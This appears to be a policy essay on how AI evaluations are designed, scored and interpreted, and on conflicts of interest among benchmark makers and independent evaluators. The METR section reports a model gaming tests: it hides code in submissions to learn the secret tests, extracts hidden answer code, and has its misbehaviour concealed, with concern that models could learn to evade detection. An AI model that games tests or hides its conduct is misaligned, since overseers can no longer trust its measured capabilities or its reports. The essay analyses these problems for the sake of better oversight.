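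If the testers predicted best, barring them entirely from interpreting results would waste useful knowledge. If outsiders who could question the testers did just as well, separating the roles would lose little as long as the two sides could talk. The experiment would also show whether testers tend to overrate or underrate a model's danger, which people can now only guess from the testers' interests. It could not show who best judges the chance of a catastrophe, because there would be no held-back answer to compare with the predictions.

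## Can a test result be reported without interpreting it?

That experiment, like most proposals for separating the roles, would start from the records of a finished test. By then, the evaluator has already chosen the tasks, set up the software around the model and decided what counts as a success. Those choices partly determine what the score can mean, and the supplier would still make them even if it were completely barred from interpreting the results.

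### Validity belongs to a claim

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores and the actions people take because of them. Most specialists in educational testing likewise don't treat validity as a fixed property of a test, although people often talk as if it were. The same exam can therefore support one claim and not another. A written test on road signs may show that somebody knows the signs, but it is poor evidence that they will drive safely.

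Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into a procedure. Whoever wants to use a score writes out the argument that leads from the test responses to the conclusion, then checks whether each step is plausible. More ambitious claims need more support. According to *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024), Kane thought that people who use test scores make at least three inferences, which he called scoring, generalization and extrapolation. Acting on the score adds a decision. Applied to the intrusion test, the argument looks like this:

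| Step | Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model broke in on one attempt in ten | A check that the scoring program recognises break-ins and nothing else |
| Generalization | It would do about as well on other simulated networks of this kind | More tasks and more runs |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well against real companies | Evidence from real networks |
| Decision | The model should stay off the market | A comparison of the harm with the benefits |

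A full ban on interpretation would stop the supplier from making claims about real companies or about release, but it would miss scoring, because "one in ten" looks like plain data. In Kane's scheme, scoring is also an inference that can be wrong, and a supplier that publishes a number has already made that inference.

The looser verdict bar has some support. Messick treated the meaning of a score and the consequences of using it as parts of one concept. Cizek objected in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that these are two incompatible concerns. If he is right, one body can show what a score means and another can defend a decision based on it, as a verdict bar assumes.

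Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity*, disagree with the whole approach. They hold that a test is valid if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the results. Validity would then be a fact about the test, regardless of what anyone claimed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies validity theory to machine learning, treats the two accounts as complementary, with one concerning what validity is and the other how anyone could know about it. The dispute matters little for a bar on interpretation, because on either account the evaluator has to decide what "hacking ability" is before writing tasks that depend on it.

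### Choices that come before the score

Messick identified two main ways a score can mislead. The test may miss part of what it is supposed to measure, or something irrelevant may affect the result. An irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when weak readers fail a history exam because its language is too complicated. An irrelevant advantage makes them too high, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. Messick conceded that people argue about what is irrelevant, because that depends on what the score is for.

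The published reasons for ARC-AGI-3's design show how many choices a test designer makes. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released this set of small puzzle games in March 2026. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains that the games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols because the foundation wanted to test reasoning, not acquired knowledge. The foundation also kept only the games that members of the public found easy enough. Its report that humans can solve all of the games is therefore partly a result of how it selected them.

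The human baseline involved another choice. Ten people tried each game. For each level, the foundation ranked only those who finished it by how many actions they took, and used roughly the middle one as the baseline, so the model has to match a typical successful player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. "Human level" could therefore mean 48% or 100%, depending on whether it refers to the average tester or the typical successful player.

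The scoring rule rewards efficiency. If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap for models that are faster than people. A model that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and a reader might easily think it had solved a quarter of the games. The foundation squared the ratio because it thought 50% would be too generous for such a model. That view is reasonable, but a rule that counted finished levels would have given the same model 100%. According to OpenAI, nobody tells the models how the benchmark scores them.

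Tests of dangerous behaviour depend on similar choices. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers try to elicit harm, how they score the answers, what kind of attacker they assume and how they sample. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

### An example with 100 runs

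Suppose an evaluator runs the intrusion test 100 times on a new model. In 40 runs the model gets through the simulated company's defences. In another 25 it cheats, for example by reading the flag from the scoring program's log, and in the remaining 35 it fails. A regulator has asked to hear about any model that succeeds at least half the time.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Calculation | Score | Does the alarm go off? |
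|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40/100 | 40% | No |
| Drop them | 40/75 | 53% | Yes |
| Count them as successes | 65/100 | 65% | Yes |

With this many runs, chance could easily move each score by about ten percentage points. The choice of rule moves it by 25.

If the regulator wants to know how often the model can break in without cheating, each rule relies on a guess about what would otherwise have happened in the 25 cheating runs. Counting them as failures assumes that the model would not have got in during any of them. Dropping them assumes that it would have done as well as in the other 75 runs, getting in about 13 times. That estimate is too high if the model cheated mainly on the tasks it found hardest. Nobody knows the true number of honest successes those 25 runs would have produced, because the model had no reason to keep trying once it had the flag. The regulator should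 know if that number is ten or more, because the model's honest success rate would then be at least 50%.

Counting cheating as success makes more sense if the regulator is worried about what the model will do to reach a goal, since criminals don't follow rules either. But the log that the model read exists only in the test, and a real company wouldn't have one.

The evaluator also has to notice the cheating. If it overlooked ten of the 25 cases, even the strictest rule would give a score of 50%.

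An evaluator barred from all interpretation could report that the model succeeded in 40% of runs, explain its scoring rule in an appendix and add nothing else. It would have complied with the bar, even though its choice of scoring rule kept the result below the regulator's threshold. The American command in Vietnam could likewise change its count of the enemy by deciding whether to include the militia. The regulator could set the scoring rule as well as the threshold, but it would then be designing part of the test.

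### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or 270 hours

METR faced this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half of the time, known as its 50% time horizon. It detected cheating, which it defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, more often than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

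METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

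The highest score here was about 24 times the lowest, compared with about 1.6 times in the invented example. For a strong model, METR's statistical fit depends heavily on a few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The scoring rule mattered so much partly because of an earlier choice about which tasks to build.

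The wording of the tasks may have contributed too. METR believes the prompts in its harness and the exact instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A designer may therefore influence how many runs are disputed as well as how those runs are counted.

METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied little on its own test for this conclusion, and mostly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

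A full bar on interpretation would probably have let METR warn that the figures were not robust, because that warning is about the test. But it would have ruled out the conclusion about AI research. Readers would have had three estimates, one of them 24 times as large as another, and OpenAI would have been the obvious one to explain them. Under a bar only on verdicts, METR could have said what it thought the model can do, though deciding whether a model has crossed a developer's threshold comes close to a verdict.

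The cheating was itself a finding. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved and concealed it. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. That argument is weaker than it may seem, because the model misbehaved fairly openly. METR partly acknowledged this, writing that it could become more worried if future models appeared to behave better, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator that drops cheating runs to estimate skill more cleanly should therefore still report them somewhere.

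METR designed, ran, scored and interpreted this test, so the roles were not separated. METR also had limited independence from the developer, OpenAI, which had to approve the post and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR said it had not changed any conclusion because of the review, but warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

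### GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%

The other case concerned the harness. In March the designers of ARC-AGI-3 announced that their official leaderboard would not use one. They had asked researchers to build harnesses around a few of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the others. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one, while on another game it scored 0% both ways. The designers concluded that a custom harness mostly measures the skill of the people who built it, and that a truly general AI wouldn't need one.

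However, a model needs software to play a game. The official software carried the model's replies from one turn to the next, but in July OpenAI complained that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest part of a game's record once the record grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised long records. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

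OpenAI recommended comparing models with tests that use these settings. That advice obviously suits OpenAI, but it uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and they contain no strategy for these games, so ARC Prize's objection to handmade harnesses doesn't fully apply. The 38.3% is hard to compare with the official leaderboard, which uses hidden games. Even the designers' documents disagree about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

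When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it on hidden games in both ways. The minimal set-up was now the "Standard" harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves its private reasoning and summarises long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six levels of reasoning effort:

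| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its memory intact and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best result on the Standard harness by 34 points. The two widely quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six results. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% could be chance.

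The foundation explained that the Standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize still believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. The leaderboard will show both results, with labels.

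ARC Prize did more than publish scores. It called Astra a step change and reported that, with the Provider Adapter, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Before launch, it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, and it admitted that this had not happened. But it declined to call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

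OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented 99.9% as the top of the benchmark and quoted the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, who called Astra "the best model we’ve ever tested". A supplier's interpretation can thus become part of a developer's marketing, which is one reason for suppliers to be more reserved. But the score could mislead even without Kamradt's comment. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. The fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

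The figure had also changed shortly before publication. OpenAI's draft for the press gave 98.6%, the result for maximum effort, and the live post gave 99.99%. OpenAI may have switched to the effort level that scored best. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was less suspicious. He said that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to explain what changed.

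In Messick's terms, the dispute is about whether forgetting is an irrelevant difficulty. Coping with the loss of its reasoning is part of the skill if the test is of whether a model can decide what to write down. But the loss is irrelevant to what a customer or a criminal could do with the product, since neither would use the model that way. Comparing the model with people doesn't settle the dispute, because the human testers had no notepad but could remember their reasoning.

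### What a bar could still achieve

A ban on interpreting results would work better alongside rules for earlier choices. If an evaluator registered its scoring rule in a plan like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose, it could not choose between scores of 40%, 53% and 65% after seeing them. METR's standing rule on cheating worked roughly this way, because readers could tell which of the three time horizons came from the usual method. But METR then had to disown that figure along with the others. A registered rule may still produce a number that means very little, especially when a model does something nobody planned for.

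An evaluator can also work out in advance how much a good result would show. Suppose it plans to send a model 520 harmful requests and wants to know whether the model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time. If none of the answers is harmful, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by (0.99/0.995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.07, which is strong evidence against it. But if the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is about 0.77, and the same result is weak evidence. Kaur uses such calculations to argue that benchmarks of ordinary size can provide useful evidence about common harms but hardly any about very rare ones. The calculation assumes that the requests are roughly independent, which is doubtful if the model realises it is being tested. Even so, publishing the calculation before the run would make it harder for an evaluator or a developer to exaggerate a clean result afterwards.

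Publishing several scorings side by side, as METR and ARC Prize did, shows readers how much the result depends on the scoring rule. But it also lets readers pick the number that suits them, and a figure quoted in a headline can easily lose the label identifying its rule. An evaluator also can't publish every version. Even six scoring choices with two options each produce 64 possible scores, so someone has to decide which few to publish and which to put first.

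Reports could also separate what happened from how the evaluator interpreted it. "The model read the flag from the scoring program's log" is an observation. Calling it cheating is a classification, and claiming that the model could have got the flag honestly is an inference. A reader who has the observation can reject the classification. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) recommends recording several judgements separately, including whether the model completed the task, whether it followed the policy, whether the output was risky and what caused any failure. In a small pilot with 54 outputs, 36 fully completed the task and 46 followed the policy, so a reader could not have told from a single "pass" which of the two was meant.

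The pilot also shows that the supposed observations need checking. Reynolds gave an AI judge the expected behaviour and had it grade the outputs. The judge disagreed with his provisional label on every output he had marked as risky or partly successful. The sample is tiny and the labels are one person's, but many evaluators use AI models to score open-ended answers, and readers will usually see the resulting numbers as data.

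The reporting format from Reuel and colleagues covers a test from its design to its publication. It has places for preregistration, the scoring method and attempts to game the test, and it traces each score to the exact set of questions and measure behind it. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on one part of a set called MATH-500. However, the median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields the researchers could check. The platform collects only what evaluators have published, and it leaves decisions made before or during a run to separate preregistration records. It would therefore not reveal that an evaluator had tried three scoring rules and reported one.

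A second body could check whether the evidence supports the claim being made. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists questions the body might ask: whether the tasks cover the whole skill or only the part that a program can easily score, whether the score predicts how the model performs in real use, and whether it agrees with related measures and differs from unrelated ones. For the intrusion test, real use would be the hardest to check, because there are few known AI break-ins to compare with the scores. The second body could at least refuse to endorse a broad claim based on narrow evidence.

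ARC Prize has something like this in a panel of three academics, who review its methods but not each result. Its policy limits the cost of any single run on the hidden games used for its leaderboard to $10,000, yet the published costs of the Astra runs range from $17,332 to $49,791. There may be a harmless explanation, such as an exception for important models, but a reviewer of individual results would have had to ask for that explanation.

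Even with these measures, someone must decide which skill to test, which tasks represent it, which people to compare the model with, and whether using a forbidden shortcut counts as ability. A standards body could make some of these decisions instead of the evaluator. Elicitation is probably the hardest to hand over, because someone has to decide when the testers have tried hard enough, and testers can't register prompts in advance if they haven't thought of them yet. Even if an evaluator published every run in full without comment, readers would see only what the model did with the tools, memory and time the evaluator gave it.

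## Conflicts of interest when one body designs, runs and explains a test

The people who choose a test's tasks, tools and scoring rule often have business ties to the companies whose models take it. These ties create an opportunity to bias the results, but showing that anyone did so requires further evidence. Critics of AI benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) don't always distinguish the opportunity for bias from evidence of it.

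### Four benchmarks and the interests behind them

| Case | Who designed it | Who paid | Who ran and scored it | Who explained the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with mathematicians it hired | OpenAI | OpenAI at first, later Epoch too | Both |
| SWE-bench Verified | University researchers wrote the original; OpenAI screened it | OpenAI, for the screening | Mostly developers, using automatic tests | Mostly developers |
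| Scale AI's leaderboards | Scale AI | Scale AI, which sells training data to developers | Scale AI | Scale AI |
| LMArena | LMArena | Donors at first, later investors and customers | Users voted; LMArena calculated the ranking | LMArena and developers |

Epoch AI, a research institute, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after the announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch later apologised and explained that the contract had prevented an earlier disclosure. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

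As a safeguard, Epoch held back about 50 problems to check whether a model did worse on those than on the ones OpenAI had seen. But a check that small might miss all but a large benefit from having seen the problems. If OpenAI has 250 problems, Epoch holds back 50, and a model can really solve a quarter of each set, the two scores could easily differ by up to about 13 percentage points by chance alone.

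In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got a score of about 10%. There are more ordinary explanations for the difference from OpenAI's December result than OpenAI exploiting its access. OpenAI had probably used more computing power in December, the released model was not the one it had tested then, and Epoch used a newer version of the problem set. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems.

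The best-documented fault in FrontierMath, errors in its problems, was unrelated to OpenAI's funding. In June 2026 Epoch published a second version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. Holding problems back could not have revealed these errors, because the same process had produced both the held-out and the shared problems. A wrong answer key would usually make models look weaker than they are, so a developer would have little reason to pay for one.

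OpenAI had a larger part in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. University researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI paid 93 software developers to screen the original problems for unclear instructions and unfair tests, and released a set of 500 that passed. OpenAI therefore chose the problems on which its own models and its rivals' models would be compared.

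In February 2026 OpenAI rejected the benchmark. The company audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A good model could therefore have lost up to 16 points because of faulty tests. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

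The audit showed that the benchmark gave distorted scores, but not that it favoured OpenAI, since every developer's models faced the same faulty tests. OpenAI might have benefited from retiring a test on which its rivals were doing well, but the problems and tests were public, so anyone could check the audit. In September, Epoch also rated the benchmark "Flawed". The people who screened the problems in 2024 had presumably looked for such faults and had no obvious reason to leave them in, but still missed them.

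Scale AI had the most obvious conflict of interest of the four. It sells developers human-written examples for training their models and publishes leaderboards that rank those models. In February 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), selected Scale as its first approved outside evaluator. Four months later Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive.

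Scale could favour a customer without meaning to. If the experts who write its training examples think much like those who write its test questions, its customers' models will have been trained on material similar to the test. Scale keeps its leaderboard questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check for overlap. There is no public evidence that a customer has benefited in this way, so the case for keeping Scale's two businesses apart rests entirely on the possibility that one could.

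The strongest evidence of actual distortion concerns LMArena, which began as a project of Berkeley researchers. LMArena ranks models by the votes of users, who see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena had let a few large developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the ones they liked. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from these comparisons, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%.

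Choosing the best of many scores can inflate a ranking even if nobody cheats. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high. LMArena replied that the versions are not equally good, so a developer that picks the favourite may be picking a better model. It also said that any developer could submit more versions, and that the paper's largest estimate of the benefit of training on LMArena's data came from a different benchmark. These replies are reasonable, and new votes after a model's release should also correct a lucky score. The critics had an interest too, since several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a smaller developer whose models appeared in the ranking.

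In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on LMArena for a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked about 30 places lower. LMArena said that Meta had not made the difference clear enough, and changed its rules. But the earlier rules had allowed what Meta did, and LMArena depended on developers to keep submitting models.

A complete ban on data suppliers interpreting their results would have done little in any of these cases. The trouble came from who had seen the test problems, which answers counted as correct and which versions of a model entered the ranking. Meta, for example, would still have ranked second if LMArena had published its table without comment.

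### Who designs, interprets and decides under the new rules

Most of the rules that governments and evaluators have written since then concern independence from the developer. None of the five in the table forbids a data supplier from interpreting its own results. The information on the American laws comes largely from Kalkar and colleagues' October 2026 survey.

| Rule | Status | Who designs the test | Who interprets it | Who decides what follows |
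|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard, in use | The evaluator | The evaluator | Usually the developer |
| California's SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | The IVO, with documented methods | The IVO | Whoever relies on the finding |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits from 2028 | The developer writes the safety framework | The auditor, on compliance | The developer, within the law |
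| EU Code of Practice | Published 2025; developers choose whether to sign | The developer and outside evaluators | Both | The developer, under EU supervision |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | IVOs, with federal frameworks | Licensed IVOs | The Commerce Department decides who may be an IVO |

In AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, tells people to withdraw from an evaluation if they or their close family hold shares in the developer. For embedded assessments, according to Charnock and colleagues, the forum also asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and avoid significant commercial ties and payments that depend on the result. These rules are meant to protect interpretation from the developer, but they still allow the same body to design, run and explain the whole test.

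Under California's law, an organisation can ask the state's Government Operations Agency to designate it as an IVO if it shows expertise, independence and documented methods. The law creates little demand for IVOs, because no developer has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut's pilot of up to five IVOs goes a little further by letting a company that passes use the result to support its case in a civil suit. This legal value makes the finding closer to a verdict and gives companies more reason to look for a lenient IVO.

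Illinois requires large developers to undergo yearly audits by a competent and financially independent auditor. Kalkar and colleagues describe these audits as assessments of catastrophic risk, but the clause quoted by Charnock and colleagues requires only an audit of compliance with the law. Among other things, the law requires the developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had met every requirement even if its framework was too weak to prevent much harm. The roles are only partly separate, because the developer still has the more important one of writing the framework.

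The EU Code of Practice helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to have their models evaluated by qualified, independent outsiders as well as by their own staff. The Code makes exceptions, including one for developers that search early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. Few evaluators are available, so that exception could apply often.

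The FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months. CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards, so the IVO would not have sole control over the design. This would come closest to having a separate body set the scoring rule. But the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Anthropic has been promoting a narrower draft. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. The evaluator's interpretation of "imminent" would therefore largely determine whether the government acted.

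### Editorial control, redaction and escalation

Until such laws take effect, contracts between developers and evaluators settle most of these questions. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*) that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

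Both companies disputed part of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text, and that evaluators could say whether it had removed anything important.

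Editorial control means deciding a report's conclusions and wording. A right of redaction lets the developer remove particular information. The two are harder to separate in practice than on paper. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what a company considers a trade secret can be the same information a reader needs to judge a risk. If a developer removes the evidence and leaves the conclusion, the evaluator has kept editorial control, but the reader has to trust the evaluator.

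Under the contract for OpenAI's pilot assessments, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable, according to an Apollo statement that Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

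The rule about confirmation has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be wrong or repeating gossip. But it lets OpenAI turn a specific criticism into a vague note that OpenAI declined to confirm something. As a related protection for its own pilot, Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor, which would make their reports hard to compare.

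Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly, with narrow redaction rights and a note whenever a redaction affects a conclusion. Current practice falls short even when the evaluator has considerable freedom. For example, METR did not need the companies' approval to publish its Frontier Risk Report, but the report left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

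An exit clause would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that an assessment had taken place. It might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but it could badly distort the published record. Suppose that five of ten assessments find serious problems and developers block four of those five. The public would then see six reports, only one of them bad. Careful readers would notice that four assessments had no published findings and suspect problems, but the developers could always say they were protecting trade secrets.

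Developers also have legal reasons for caution, because courts may find it easier to demand internal documents that a company has shared with an evaluator. This risk became less remote in November 2026, when California sued OpenAI. ITPro reported that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

An evaluator also needs to know whom to tell if it finds something dangerous and the developer does nothing, which is what escalation means in these contracts. METR's report on its March 2026 work at Anthropic described no formal procedure for this. Anthropic nevertheless fixed one bug, which had left some of its agents' activity unmonitored, within 24 hours of METR finding it. Goodwill was enough in that case, but the fix was presumably easy. Relying on goodwill would be much riskier if a finding called for delaying an important model.

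Charnock and colleagues propose that an evaluator first go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body such as the board, and in exceptional cases to the government. Transluce's published terms include the first two steps but don't mention a government body. Transluce can take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or it can go directly to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is still part of the organisation under assessment, so that organisation decides what to do with the findings.

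### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, who can tell them which records exist and what they mean. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 raised the question of how freely employees can do this. On 1 October the company confirmed that it had dismissed three safety employees, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and the allegations included sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

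The three gave their own account a week later. Korbak wrote that he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

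Balesni said that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and denied it. Wang wrote that the dismissals told remaining employees that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reported that the three also denied, in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside assessors in.

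OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October that an investigation had found clear policy violations and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, said they had encouraged all three researchers to challenge ideas, and declined to argue about the details in public. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reported both accounts and noted that the company repeated its commitment to embedded assessors.

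Both sides describe a dispute about how the researchers handled information, and two of the three researchers say it concerned their contact with outsiders. The sides disagree about whether anyone broke a rule and whether the rule was the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, and the researchers can hardly disprove allegations that they say nobody explained to them. Outsiders have no good way to decide between the two accounts, because the public statements would look much the same whether a company dismissed people for leaking secrets or used a vague policy to get rid of critics.

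Whoever is right, METR lost its main technical contact at OpenAI, and other employees now have a reason to say less to outsiders. The November pilot has more formal rules for such conversations. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive talk, NPR reported. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Clear rules may protect staff who would otherwise have to guess what they can say. But an employee who wants to report a problem that managers would prefer to ignore is unlikely to tell them first.

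An interpreter who has only the records a developer hands over is in an even worse position. If the roles were fully separate, the people interpreting the data might never meet the developer's employees.

### Paying and assigning evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues would change who chooses and pays the evaluator. They compare the present arrangement to that of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many risky mortgage securities carried top ratings until the housing market collapsed.

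Under the proposed mandatory common fund, each developer's fee would reflect how much work its models create. IVOs would bid for each job by submitting an evaluation plan. A committee would first reject bids from IVOs without the necessary skills or security, then compare prices. If several IVOs qualified, it could assign the work by rotation. A developer could object to an IVO only for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, regardless of whether the results were favourable or how many failures the IVO found.

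Other industries already do parts of this. Publicly traded American companies pay a compulsory fee that supports the body overseeing their auditors. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post, through an irrevocable trust. The trust began with $130 million for six years, but the board still relies on Meta to add more. A voluntary fund for AI evaluation would have the same weakness.

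The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, which combined random assignment and a central fund with rechecks, is the best evidence that such a system can produce more honest data. A fund would also have prevented some of the trouble with FrontierMath, because OpenAI would not have been a customer who could ask for the problems, but it would not have corrected the answer keys. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that an IVO should not sell advice or repairs to the companies it evaluates. That rule might be more useful for Scale, but it would have to include training data to cover Scale's business.

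A tester's commercial ties to a developer can be subtler than payment for a test. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's embedded work for OpenAI's researchers looked much like contract work. Mowshowitz also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a company that could one day sell itself to the developer it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, however much a central fund pays it.

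Assigned evaluators would still usually design, run and interpret their own tests. Fully separating those roles would require a second group of qualified people for each assessment, from a pool that is already small. Developers release a new model about every two months on average, so an assessment can soon be out of date.

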